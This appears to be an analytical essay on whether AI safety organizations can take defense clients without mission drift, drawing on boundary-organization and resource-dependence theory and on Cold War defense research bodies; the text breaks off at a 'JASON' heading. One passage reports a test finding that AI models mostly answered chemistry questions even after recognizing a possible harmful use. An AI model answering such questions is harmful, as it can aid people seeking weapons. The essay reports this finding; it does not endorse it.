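# Can an AI safety organization serve defense clients without mission drift?

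## AI safety organizations, defense clients and what counts as drift

AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. An AI safety organization is any organization whose stated purpose includes reducing such harm. Some also work for defense clients, meaning militaries, defense ministries and intelligence agencies that pay for an organization's work or direct it. The largest such client is the US Department of Defense, also called the Pentagon and, since September 2025, the Department of War.

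Technology companies used to keep their distance from armed forces. *Faculty AI’s defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech* (Coulter, 2025) describes how, in 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to interpret drone footage. At least a dozen resigned, and Google withdrew. But in July 2025 the Pentagon engaged Google, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, to build prototype AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for military use, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026).

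People who defend such work usually begin by pointing out that armies will adopt AI anyway. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that the technology will bring new risks and that "we want the people defending the United States to have the best tools." A similar argument can be made on safety grounds. Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon has sharply cut its own efforts to test major weapons systems and to assess the risk of civilian harm, so competent outside testers could fill a gap. But the cuts should also worry those testers, since a client that reduces its own testing may not welcome bad news from outsiders.

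Critics think the influence runs the other way. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of "safety revisionism", which means replacing the established methods and vocabulary of safety engineering with looser ones. It argues that this speeds up military adoption and lowers the standard a system has to meet. On this view, safety specialists who go to work for the military give it the reassuring label of "safety" but change little else.

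### Four kinds of organization

Government institutes test AI models for the state. The best-established is Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science and technology ministry. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in leading models before their release. It has no legal power, though, to make developers hand over their models. For defense, it tests models to assess the risks of advanced AI, working with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the science arm of the Ministry of Defence. It is debatable whether the laboratory counts as a client, because the government announced a partnership without mentioning a fee or a right to direct the work. The US institute has a similar tie to defense. In 2024 it set up a taskforce on AI and national security, which it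 chairs and on which the Pentagon has a seat, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

Nonprofit research and evaluation groups mostly provide policy analysis, and sometimes testing. The RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology is part of RAND, a US research organization that has advised the American military since the early Cold War. Its researchers study how to protect AI systems from theft and how AI could help someone make a biological weapon. They also run a risk evaluation program with METR, a smaller nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), director Sella Nevo describes the center's main role as bringing the technology, national security and policy communities together. Scholars call an organization in this position a boundary organization, meaning one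 that works between two communities, such as science and government, and answers to both.

The center is funded differently from RAND, its parent. According to RAND, donors support much of the center's research, and its staff choose many of the questions themselves. Government clients dominate elsewhere in the organization. Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025), a ranking of US government contractors, lists RAND with $262.9 million in revenue, of which $171.0 million, or 65 percent, came from defense. Much of RAND's military research takes place in federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), US bodies that a nonprofit, university or company runs under a long-term agreement with a government agency. That agency, called the sponsor, oversees the FFRDC and decides whether to renew the agreement. RAND's *About NSRD* states that RAND runs four FFRDCs, three of them for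 parts of the Pentagon. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have the Pentagon appoint FFRDCs as outside assessors of the standards for evaluating advanced AI.

METR is a useful comparison because it does similar work to the RAND center but has different institutional ties. It lists AI companies and civilian government bodies as partners and is funded by donations. Its policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it could not remove.

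Consultancies sell staff time by the project, some of it for building software and some for assurance, which means gathering evidence that a system is fit for its intended use. Faculty, a London firm, does safety work for OpenAI and other developers, according to Tech.eu's *UK AI firm Faculty to be acquired by consulting giant Accenture* (2026). Faculty also offers military customers custom machine learning software and specialists to help deploy it, according to its *Applied AI for defence*. Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* reported that Faculty, which had run tests for the British institute since 2023, was also developing AI for military drones with a start-up, Hadean. The work included software to identify subjects and track moving objects.

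The last kind is the AI developer with a safety mission, which sells the model itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its purpose as developing powerful AI safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* recounts how the Pentagon cleared Claude for use on classified systems, then clashed with Anthropic over two uses the company would not allow (fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans), and in March 2026 designated the company a "supply chain risk". Unlike the other three kinds, a developer produces the technology whose dangers it promises to reduce, so its commercial interests already compete with its safety purpose before it takes on any defense clients.

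### A definition that can be checked

Mission drift is a lasting gap between an organization's stated purpose and what it does, where its governing body has not openly chosen that gap. People often use the phrase more broadly, for any change they regret. Each part of the definition used here requires a different kind of evidence.

The stated purpose has to come from a dated text, ideally one from before the defense client arrived, and be read as it was meant at the time. The charge of safety revisionism matters here because an institute could keep the sentence "we make AI safe" on its website for ten years while "safe" changed in meaning from "unlikely to kill bystanders" to "hard for foreign spies to steal". That drift would show up in a comparison of its early and later projects, but not of its mission statements.

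Drift must be lasting, so a single awkward contract or late report doesn't count. There is no natural cutoff, but a gap that persists through two annual budgets, or continues after the contract that caused it ends, is hard to dismiss as a scheduling accident.

Drift differs from a change of mission in that nobody openly chose the gap. In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, as the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* records. A minister told Parliament the same. Even if the decision was wrong, it was not drift, because a responsible official made it in public. It is harder to say what the decision covered. Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change", but the AI Now Institute's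 *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* describes the new defense partnership as a sign that the government was turning toward the use of advanced AI in its military and security services. Kyle announced that the institute's task was to assess risks, so if its staff began helping the armed forces to field models, the 2025 decision would not cover that work, and it would start to count as drift.

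An organization is growing, not drifting, when it adds work that its purpose covers and the older work keeps its people, budget and freedom to publish. Suppose an evaluator has twenty people testing models for accident risks and hires thirty more to run similar tests for a defense ministry. The share of its effort that goes to civilian work has fallen from all to two fifths, but that drop alone doesn't establish drift, however alarming it looks. If the original twenty still choose their own questions and publish the answers, nothing has been lost. If the ministry's deadlines keep pulling them off their own projects, the organization has begun to drift.

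Four signs are visible from outside, or nearly so.

The research agenda moves toward what the client wants to know. This can happen without orders from the client, if the organization simply asks it where to start. When Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, set out to develop one with the US institute, it asked the government which area of national security to begin with, and the government picked chemistry, the company's policy chief told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). That choice was sensible and harmless, but if an organization deferred to its client this way for a decade, the client's choices could determine most of what the organization knows. A fair check compares the organization with similar groups that have no defense clients, because a whole field may turn to a new danger for good reasons.

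One sign of drift is that findings soften, as when a draft calls a system unreliable and the final version calls it promising. This is the sign most closely tied to client capture, in which a professional's judgment comes to serve the client's interests instead of the standards the professional should uphold. It is also the hardest to detect, because doing so requires access to drafts or a second team that tests the same system and reports to someone else. A milder report may simply mean that the system improved.

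One sign of drift is that an organization leaves its findings unpublished. This sign is the easiest to track because outsiders can count reports, but they need to look for results, not test questions. Scale withheld the 600 questions in its chemistry test so that developers could not train their models on them, but it released the results, including the finding that models mostly answered questions even when they had recognized a possible harmful use. When results are secret, the public has only the tester's word, though some results, such as a working recipe for a weapon, should stay secret under any mission.

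An organization may drift as people who share the client's aims replace its staff and leaders. Turnover alone is weak evidence of this, and so is a military background, which people who test for nuclear or cyber risks may well need. It is stronger evidence if the people who left had disagreed with the client and no one who remains is willing to.

An organization can show these signs for reasons other than defense work. The US institute, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research and lost two directors in 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). But the outside influence that former officials described there came from the White House rather than a defense client. The White House had asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Early in 2026, around the time of its quarrel with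 the Pentagon, Anthropic withdrew a commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI. The Center for AI Safety, which criticized the withdrawal, attributed it to competition with other developers. Anthropic also changed the policy openly, so the change would not count as drift whatever its cause.

### Why the answer depends on the mission

Mission drift is a gap between an organization's purpose and its conduct, so the same contract can create a gap in one organization and close one in another. Judgments about drift can differ widely across three missions that people call "AI safety": preventing catastrophic accidents, keeping AI out of weapons, and helping democracies use AI safely.

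| Work for a defense client | Prevent catastrophic accidents | Keep AI out of weapons | Help democracies use AI safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether public models could help a novice make a chemical weapon | Serves the mission | Compatible | Serves the mission |
| Measuring how often a targeting system errs, before the army fields it | Serves it if a bad result can delay the system | Breach | Serves the mission |
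| Writing software that lets drones identify and track people | Outside the mission, perhaps contrary to it | Breach | Serves it if the client is a democracy and tests the software properly |
| Supplying a general model for intelligence analysis | Depends on the controls around the model | Compatible until the output feeds targeting | Serves it, unless the client turns the model on its own citizens |

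The second row is the one people disagree about, though neither side is confused about the facts. Someone who wants fewer accidents has good reason to measure the targeting system's errors, because an untested system will probably kill more people by mistake. But someone who wants AI kept out of weapons has to refuse, because the test helps get the weapon fielded and makes it easier to justify.

Much public criticism measures an organization against a mission it never adopted. Anthropic's two limits left room for a wide range of military work, and they make sense for a company that wants democracies to have AI under certain conditions. A pacifist may object to that purpose, but the objection doesn't show that the company has abandoned it. Other missions are so broad that no contract could breach them. Phoenix Court's *Voices that Matter* (2026), an investor's account of Faculty, gives the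 firm's aim as making AI more useful and ensuring its "safe and widespread adoption." Drone software can count as "widespread" adoption and a safety audit as "safe" adoption, but the phrase doesn't settle what should happen when the two aims conflict. For organizations with aims this broad, the test of drift is whether they keep their narrower promises, such as a publication policy, a rule on conflicts of interest, or a use restriction, which is a contract term that forbids the client certain uses of a product.

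Whether an AI safety organization can serve a defense client without drifting is therefore a question about particular organizations with particular missions, and evidence can answer it. Answering it requires identifying the pressures the client puts on the organization and the safeguards, meaning rules or structures meant to hold the organization to its purpose, that resist each pressure. It also requires comparing the record on the four signs of drift where such safeguards existed and where they did not. Years in which the client's interests matched the mission are weak evidence, because the safeguards were not tested. The most informative cases are those in which an organization found something its client did not want to hear, or refused something its client wanted to buy.

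## Answering to two sides: what boundary organization research says

An evaluator that works for a defense ministry has to satisfy both the ministry, which wants reports that help it decide what to buy, and other researchers, who judge whether the tests were sound. Scholars of science policy call this dual accountability. Since the 1990s they have studied it mostly in bodies that stand between scientists and regulators or farmers. Some of them have concluded that answering to two sides can make an organization more stable. It is less clear that this holds in defense, where there is often one buyer and the results are secret. One test case is a research group that served the heads of the US armed services from 1948 to 1976.

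### From boundary work to boundary organizations

The theory grew out of an old question about what separates science from everything else. Philosophers had proposed criteria, such as whether evidence could prove a claim false. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn looked at how people draw the line in practice, and called this boundary work. Scientists do it when they expel a fraud or dismiss a rival field as pseudoscience. *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston 2001) explains that other researchers then applied the idea to experts who advise regulators. One of them, Sheila Jasanoff, studied the scientific advisory committees of US regulatory agencies. She found that policy making was easier when scientists and officials let the scientific and political parts of the job blur than when they insisted on a clean division.

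But when the line between science and politics blurs, politicians may start to dictate findings, or scientists may present political choices as expert judgments. Nobody had worked out how much blurring was too much. David Guston, a scholar of science policy, looked for organizations whose staff negotiate that line every day. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) lists three features of such organizations.

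Creating products that both sides can use for their own ends helps an organization that answers to both. Sociologists call these products boundary objects. A patent, for example, lets scientists prove that they made a discovery first and lets politicians count what the research budget bought. Neither group has to accept the other's idea of what a patent is for. Some shared products also change how both sides work, such as a model agreement for joint research that government laboratories and companies adopt.

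People from both sides take part in the work, usually with professionals who mediate between them.

Finally, the organization has "distinct lines of accountability to each" side. This separation matters a great deal in defense.

American county agricultural educators show all three features. They turn research from a state's agricultural college into advice for local farmers, and take the farmers' questions back to the college. The college employs them, but an elected county committee helps set their priorities and can recommend firing them. David Cash, a contributor to the workshop report, interviewed more than 80 people and surveyed 220 of these educators to see how they dealt with the depletion of the High Plains aquifer, which lies under parts of eight states. Their most useful shared products were models of crops and groundwater. Farmers supplied realistic inputs and scientists the underlying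 research, and Cash concluded that neither group alone could have built a model that was both relevant and scientifically respectable.

### One agent, two principals

Guston (2000), in *Between Politics and Science*, explains accountability using principal-agent theory from economics. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who usually knows more about it. A ministry hires an evaluator because it can't run the tests itself, and for the same reason it can't easily tell a good evaluator from a bad one. Economists call this adverse selection. The usual example is health insurance, which appeals most to the people most likely to get sick. After signing the contract, the ministry still can't see how carefully the evaluator works or whose interests it favors. This is moral hazard, and the usual example is fire insurance, which gives a building's owner a reason to burn it down.

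Principals try to protect themselves by monitoring the agent, rewarding results they can observe, or hiring several agents who compete. But monitoring alone does not make the relationship stable. *Principal–agent theory and research policy* (Braun and Guston, 2003) describes a game devised by van der Meulen in which the principal either trusts or monitors and the agent either complies or does not. In every combination, at least one of them would do better by changing its choice. If the agent complies, monitoring wastes money, so the principal stops. The agent then gains by not complying, so the principal starts monitoring again, which gives the agent a reason to comply. Van der Meulen found that cooperation can last if both expect a long relationship, and that peer review, agreement on goals, competition between agents and a body that mediates between principal and agent all help.

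A second principal complicates this. Braun and Guston mention that having several principals is usually an advantage to the agent, presumably because it can play one off against another. It is just as easy to imagine two principals pulling the agent in opposite directions, but Guston expects neither outcome, for the reasons below.

Each principal needs something that it can't produce alone. Politicians who pay for research need assurance that it is honest and useful, while scientists need money and some protection from interference. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees investigations of scientific misconduct, both reassures politicians that researchers behave ethically and protects researchers from direct political interference. Each principal also controls something the organization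 needs, such as a budget or the cooperation of good scientists. If the organization leans toward one side, the other can withdraw. The organization may then become less useful even to the side it favored, because a politician who wants scientific backing has no use for a report that scientists disown. The safest course is therefore to produce work that both sides can accept. Disagreements continue, but the staff settle them internally, one study at a time, so the arrangement looks stable from outside. Guston compares this to James Madison's idea that rival interests in a government can check one another.

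His leading illustration is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions. Democrats and Republicans sat on its governing board and used its studies, so its analysts could not rely on pleasing only one party, and they earned a reputation for neutrality. In 1995, a new Republican majority closed the office, mainly to show that it was serious about cutting spending. Having two principals had protected the office's analysis, but it did not prevent the closure because both parties belonged to the same Congress, which provided all the funding.

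One side can also capture a boundary organization. Research councils, the public bodies that hand out grants, stand between governments and scientists much as the theory requires. But Braun and Guston report that scientists' interests dominated the councils in the decades after the Second World War, and that political interests were taking over by 2003. A second principal may therefore do little to prevent capture if it is weak.

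The theory is also difficult to apply to mission drift because Guston counts a boundary organization as successful when it pleases both principals. This criterion measures stability, and an organization can be stable while it drifts. If a safety institute's donors and the ministry it serves both came to prefer milder reports, the institute could give up its purpose without upsetting anyone it answers to.

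### Credible, salient and legitimate

Two principals can read the same report and judge it differently because they want different things from it. *Toward a General Theory of Boundary Work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes three criteria for judging information. Information is credible if people think it is technically sound, salient if it bears on the decision they face, and legitimate if they think it is fair, unbiased and respectful of everyone with a stake. Research suggests that technical information influences policy more when several parties with different interests think it meets all three.

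Steps that improve a report by one criterion can make it worse by another. The Health Effects Institute, one of the cases in the workshop report, is an example. In the late 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry did not trust each other's research on vehicle exhaust, so they agreed to fund an independent institute, paying about $3 million each. The two sponsors approved the members of its board, but the board then ran the institute without them. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor. One committee of scientists asked the sponsors what they needed to know, then chose and supervised the projects. A separate committee reviewed the results, and the institute published the committee's critique together with the researchers' report.

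The institute was well designed to make its findings credible to two opponents. But when the National Academy of Sciences reviewed it in 1993, it found that the research was of high quality but not relevant or timely enough. All that checking probably caused some of the delay. The Academy recommended a closer relationship with the sponsors and less insistence on equal funding, which meant loosening some of the protections that had made the institute trustworthy. By contrast, an evaluator that put its staff inside a ministry would produce timely, relevant reports, but outsiders would have less reason to believe them.

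How to strike the balance depends on what the information is for. Clark and colleagues studied a research program on tropical forests and farming with sites in the Amazon, the Congo Basin, Thailand, the Philippines and Indonesia, and found six kinds of boundary work, more than earlier studies had documented. Advising one farmer or minister on their own decision called for different arrangements from informing a negotiation among people who disagree. Defense evaluation can involve either kind of work. A ministry will tend to treat a test as private advice about its own purchase, but for the company that built the system, the legislators who fund it and the people it might harm, the same test is evidence in a dispute.

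### An unreliable model

Suppose a defense ministry wants to buy a language model that summarizes field reports for commanders. It asks an AI safety organization to test the model on 1,000 sets of reports. For 40 sets, the summary invents or omits something that could change a commander's decision. Half of these errors occur in the 100 sets where the reports contradict one another, so the error rate is 20 percent for those sets and about 2 percent for the rest.

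The ministry wants the result before its purchasing deadline. It wants to know how the model compares with staff officers, who also make mistakes, and whether the vendor can fix the problem. It also, understandably, wants the weakness kept quiet, since an enemy who learned of it could plant contradictory reports.

Other researchers want the test cases, the scoring rules and the exact model version so they can check whether the 40 errors are real and whether similar models make them too. The public wants to know whether the ministry bought the model anyway. Some people may have a more urgent interest, because a hospital could be using the same model to summarize patients' records.

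The evaluator's duties conflict in several ways. It has promised the ministry confidentiality, but it has good reason to warn the hospital. It also has to answer the ministry promptly while being as careful as its fellow researchers expect. With only 100 contradictory cases, the 20 percent figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Testing 1,000 such cases would cut the margin to about 2.5 points, but might make the evaluator miss the deadline. If it helps the vendor repair the model, it will be checking its own work when it next runs the test.

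A boundary object can remove part of the conflict. The evaluator could write a public report that describes its method and the general weakness, with a confidential annex on how the ministry plans to use the model. Researchers could check the public report, the hospital would be warned about the weakness, and the ministry could keep its plans private. This arrangement fails if the ministry objects that even a general description of the weakness would help an enemy exploit it.

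At that point it matters who can act on the decision. The ministry can end the contract. Other researchers can think less of the evaluator, but only if they find out that it withheld something, and most of the public has never heard of the evaluator. In practice, the evaluator has a second principal only if someone besides the ministry, such as the evaluator's board, a donor or a legislative committee, has the right to see the finding and the power to act if the evaluator withholds it.

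### The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group

The best-known cases in this literature have features that defense work often lacks. The Health Effects Institute published its results, and its two funders were a regulator and the industry it regulated. Guston thinks a boundary organization is stable because it responds to opposing authorities, and he expressly contrasts this with insulation. Writers on defense research have explained independence differently. The Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995) describes a recurring conflict between Pentagon research centers that wanted to do free research and sponsors that wanted immediately useful results. It attributes the centers' standing as honest brokers at least as much to their insulation from their customers as to insulation from industry.

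The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group allows some comparison of the two ideas because its links to its client changed several times. James Forrestal, the first US defense secretary, created it in December 1948 to give impartial advice on weapons. According to the National Archives' *The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group* (2018), the Air Force wanted money for a giant bomber, the Navy wanted it for a giant aircraft carrier, and the two were competing bitterly, but the country's leaders had no independent analysis to help them choose. The group worked mainly for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who chose its first subjects and required it to submit an outline for approval before starting five of its first six studies.

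The fullest account is *Analytical Support for the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, a 1979 history that John Ponturo wrote for his employer, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). IDA was a party to the main dispute, and Ponturo warns readers that this may have biased him. To limit the bias, he relied almost entirely on government records and had outsiders examine his account. He did not try to judge the quality of the group's studies, so the history is better evidence about who controlled the work than about whether the work was right.

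At first the group had about 50 professional staff, half of them officers and half civilians, all in government service. It struggled to recruit scientists on civil service terms, so in 1956, at the Pentagon's urging, five universities set up IDA to employ them. Nearly all the civilian analysts moved to IDA's payroll and kept working in the Pentagon, in mixed teams with the officers. The head of IDA's division there was also the group's director of research, a government post, and in that double role he chaired the board that reviewed the group's studies.

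The arrangement had two of Guston's three features, since both sides worked on every study and both used the results. But the lines of accountability were unclear. If a study was bland, a reader could not tell whether the scientists had found little or the officers had persuaded them to leave things out. IDA's president, Richard Bissell, later told a congressional committee that the formal documents did not make clear whether his institute or the group's military director was ultimately responsible for the finished work.

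In April 1962 a task force under the White House budget director, David Bell, warned that government contracting had blurred the line between public and private bodies, and that agencies could damage the objectivity of outside advisers by controlling them too closely. In July the Pentagon's research chief, Harold Brown, ordered IDA to send its reports directly to the Joint Chiefs and the defense secretary's office, allowed officers to attach their own comments, and barred anyone from holding both posts.

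The group's director, Lieutenant General William Ennis, objected that the order left him so little to do that his position should be abolished. The Joint Chiefs asked Brown's superiors to withdraw the order, and they had a serious argument. The scientists needed war plans and other sensitive data, which the services were willing to share because officers took part in the studies and controlled where the information went. An independent contractor's reports might be freer of military influence but based on worse evidence. The Chiefs added that they knew of no case in which military pressure had harmed the group's objectivity. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because such a case would have been hard to spot when nobody could tell whose findings the reports contained.

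In August the Pentagon settled on a compromise. The posts stayed separate, and IDA's report would appear as an identifiable part of the group's report. Officers could still disagree with the scientists, but readers would see both views.

Separating the two parts seems to have helped. People in the Pentagon had complained that the group "watered down" its studies until every service could accept them, and according to IDA's history, the separation largely avoided this problem. IDA gained independence from the change, so its judgment warrants some skepticism, but it is consistent with Guston's insistence on distinct lines.

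Yet the group had delivered bad news well before 1962. In a top secret 1952 study, it estimated that a city defended by missiles had an 80 percent chance of shooting down a single bomber at medium or high altitude, but that the defenses would be two to ten times less effective against several bombers. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs asked how reliable the country's new nuclear missiles would be in war. The group answered that past tests had been too artificial, and the data too poor, for any confident estimate. It then drew up guidelines for more realistic tests, which shaped many of the Pentagon's later decisions about missile testing. The missile case resembles that of the unreliable AI model, and the group told its client the truth while one man still held both posts.

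Rivalry among the services probably explains part of this. The services disagreed with each other and with the manufacturers about how well the missiles worked, so a skeptical finding was likely to please someone. Officers from every service criticized the group's drafts, which made it hard to favor one service. The group also had two official sponsors, the Joint Chiefs and the defense secretary's office, and IDA's history credits this arrangement with protecting the group from partisan pressure. So Guston's mechanism operated in a defense setting, even though the results were secret.

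A second principal, however, protects an organization only on matters where the two principals disagree. The Navy would object if the group flattered the Air Force, and the secretary's staff would object if it flattered the Chiefs, but none of them had much reason to challenge an assumption that the whole Pentagon shared. Similarly, two military commands that hired the same AI evaluator might keep it honest about whose system worked better, but they would be no help if both were in a hurry to deploy AI.

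The principal outside the Pentagon was IDA's own management, which answered to trustees from the universities, but it had trouble acting as one. Under rules agreed in 1960, only IDA's president and research director could review what IDA's staff produced for the group, and even they could not see the most sensitive material. After the 1962 settlement, Bissell claimed the ordinary rights of a manager, including the right to assign staff and to decide when a study was ready. Ennis's successor, Lieutenant General Harvey Alness, wanted IDA's division to run almost independently of Bissell. The Joint Chiefs sided with Alness, and in March 1963 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, agreed that IDA must keep a separate division for them.

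The quarrel continued, and that October Pentagon officials told the trustees to change IDA's leadership or expect to lose the contract. The trustees supported Bissell's position at first, but he soon lost his post, as did Alness and the head of the division. In a new contract, the client made the group's military director responsible again for IDA's reports, taking back part of the independence IDA had gained in 1962.

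The last change came in 1967, when Maxwell Taylor, a retired general and the second IDA president after Bissell, dissolved the special division and put its analysts under central management. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1963, Taylor had written to Bissell to insist that the division stay.

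## Dependence on one large client

Pentagon officials prevailed over IDA in 1963 after threatening to end its contract. An AI evaluator that relied on one client might give in without such a threat, because its managers could work out which reports would endanger next year's salaries.

### Where a client's power comes from

Organizations need things they can't produce themselves, such as money, data and skilled staff, and whoever supplies those things gains influence over them. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) builds a general theory on this observation, and scholars call the theory resource dependence. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, a supplier's power depends on how important the resource is, how few others control it, and how freely the supplier can decide who gets it.

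A client's importance to an evaluator depends partly on how much of the evaluator's work it pays for. A client that pays for 60 percent matters more than one that pays for 5 percent. But a small contribution can be just as hard to do without. If an evaluator's best work relies on a ministry's classified data, the ministry has great power over the evaluator even if it pays for only a tenth of the work.

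Control over who gets the money depends on the contract and the law behind it. An official who can decline to renew a one-year contract has more control than a minister who must persuade an independent research council to stop a five-year grant. The number of other possible funders also matters. RAND's AI center, for example, can turn to donors, while an evaluator whose tests are useful only to one army has no other buyer.

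Clients can depend on evaluators too. Later researchers therefore distinguished power imbalance (how much more one side needs the other) from mutual dependence (how much they need each other in total). If a ministry has only one security-cleared evaluator and must approve a system by spring, losing the contract would hurt the ministry as well. It might hurt the evaluator more, but both have a reason to keep the contract.

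Pfeffer and Salancik thought that dependence produces obedience only under certain conditions, one of which is that the client can see whether the organization is doing what it wants. A ministry can more easily see who runs an evaluator and which subjects it studies than how its staff scored a particular test. If the theory is right, we should expect clients to try to influence leadership and research agendas more often than individual findings.

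The evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. In one of the book's two case studies, American defense contractors that relied more on government sales tended to be more forthcoming when asked how they recruited women, at a time when the government was pressing contractors to recruit them. But how a company answers a letter is weak evidence of whether it would change a technical judgment. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) discusses the complaint, which it traces to Pfeffer, that the theory has become little more than an appealing metaphor. The theory is also easy to fit to any outcome after the fact, by assuming that an organization that gave in was dependent and one that refused had alternatives. A fairer test is to look at an organization's accounts and contracts first, then see whether they predict what it does under pressure.

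### An invented evaluator

A hypothetical example shows why a client's share of income matters so much. An evaluator takes in and spends $10 million a year and has about $3.3 million in reserves, enough to cover four months. It finds that a system its defense client wants to field is unreliable. It has a 10 percent chance of losing the contract next year if it words its report mildly, and a 40 percent chance if it reports the problem in full.

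| | Contract is 60% of income | Contract is 20% of income |
|---|---|---|
| Annual value of the contract | $6 million | $2 million |
| Expected annual loss from reporting in full | $1.8 million | $0.6 million |
| Monthly shortfall if the client cancels | $500,000 | $167,000 |
| Time until reserves run out | About 7 months | 20 months |

The expected loss is the extra risk, 30 percentage points, times the contract's value. If costs stay the same, the reserves last for the four months divided by the contract's share of income. If finding a new funder takes a year, the evaluator with the smaller contract will still have eight months of reserves left at that point, while the other will have run out of money five months earlier.

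In practice, costs would fall, because the evaluator would no longer do the client's work. If it could cut half the contract's costs at once, its reserves would last twice as long in either case. But most of those costs are salaries, and laying off testers would leave the evaluator with less to offer the next client.

A mild report also carries financial risk, since other funders might leave if they found out. Suppose all of them would. The evaluator with the large contract has $4 million of other income, so a mild report pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 45 percent ($1.8 million divided by $4 million). The evaluator with the small contract has $8 million of other income and much less to gain, so a mild report pays only if the chance is below 7.5 percent. Most people who run safety organizations would refuse to decide this way, but the same incentives apply to choices that feel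 less dishonest, such as how to word a summary or which system to test next.

The results also depend heavily on how the client reacts to bad news. If the client welcomes it, and a full report raises the risk of losing the contract only from 10 to 12 percent, the evaluator's expected loss is just $120,000 even with the large contract. An organization with such a client may feel independent for years, but a new minister or commander can take a different view within weeks, far too little time to find other sources of income.

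### Research on hybrid organizations

Charities that earn money have faced a similar problem. Researchers call an organization that combines a social mission with a business a "hybrid". *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) distinguishes two ideal types. In a differentiated hybrid, the customers and the people the organization exists to help are separate groups, as when a museum uses its shop's profits to pay for free school visits. In an integrated hybrid, they are the same people. For instance, a lender that makes small loans to the poor earns interest from the people it is supposed to help.

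AI safety organizations can resemble either type. One that writes logistics software for an army and spends the profits on public research is differentiated. Its software business could grow until the research is an afterthought, but this would be visible in its accounts. An organization that an army pays to find dangerous faults is closer to the integrated type, since it would want to find those faults anyway. Drift is harder to spot here, because the staff could gradually focus on the faults the client wants to fix and neglect the ones it would prefer not to know about, while spending on "safety testing" stayed the same.

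Ebrahim and colleagues give the governing board much of the responsibility for balancing the two goals. The board's role matters because the people an organization is supposed to protect often have no contract they can cancel. Managers can also change how the work is organized. Cornforth's *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* (2014) divides their strategies into those that put the commercial and social work in separate parts of the organization and those that combine them, for example by choosing and training staff who care about both. Separation can keep a defense client's deadlines from affecting the public research team, but it won't help much if both teams depend on the same government for funding.

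Not everyone thinks drift is bad. Grimes, Williams and Zhao (2019), in *Anchors Aweigh*, point out that acting inconsistently can lose an organization its supporters but may also be necessary for its survival. Grimes (2019) tells investors it is "lazy" to assume that a new direction will harm a company. In a reply, *Anchors Aweigh?*, Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) argue that scholars need a theory of missions before they can have a theory of drift. This matters in practice for AI safety organizations because their missions differ in how much military work they allow.

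Most of this research is theoretical, and the empirical studies tend to be small. Comparisons of a few businesses that employ people who struggle to find work suggest that having board members from both the commercial and the social side helps a business pay attention to both its commercial and social goals. But such boards also have quarrels, which can distract them from either goal. These businesses do very different work from weapons testing, so better evidence comes from research bodies that displeased a government they relied on.

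### The Operations Research Office

The US Army set up the Operations Research Office in 1948 to study ground warfare scientifically. Johns Hopkins University ran it under contract, with Ellis Johnson as director. The office sent analysts to Korea during the war. In 1951 it also studied the Army's use of Black soldiers and recommended ending racial segregation, which many officers still defended.

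The office relied heavily on the Army, and research centers of this kind could not easily find other customers. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they got privileged access to information in return for agreeing not to compete for federal work or serve commercial clients. Until 1984, the government had no common policy to protect them. Each agency regulated its own centers, and the right to release a study outside the agency was usually negotiated case by case.

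Relations with the Army worsened as it sought more control over the office. The Army eventually asked Johns Hopkins to remove Johnson, but the university refused. In 1961 the contract ended, and the staff moved to a new nonprofit, the Research Analysis Corporation, under a different head.

The Army got rid of the director even though Johns Hopkins refused to remove him. The university could refuse because it had students, a hospital and plenty of other research. But its analysts had to follow the Army's funding if they wanted to keep doing the work they knew. The Army needed them as well, since they had spent up to 13 years learning its problems and held the necessary security clearances. That is probably why it kept the team together instead of starting again.

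This is a mixed precedent for an AI safety group inside a university or a larger nonprofit. A rich parent organization can refuse to fire someone, but the client can respond by taking its money and the staff elsewhere. Still, the refusal had some value, because outsiders are much more likely to notice the end of a contract with a well-known university than a forced resignation, which they can easily mistake for a career move.

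The episode is good evidence that a dominant client can replace an organization's leader and its parent, but much weaker evidence that it can change the findings. To show that the new body told the Army what it wanted to hear, someone would have to compare studies of similar questions from before and after 1961, allowing for changes in the Army's needs.

### JASON

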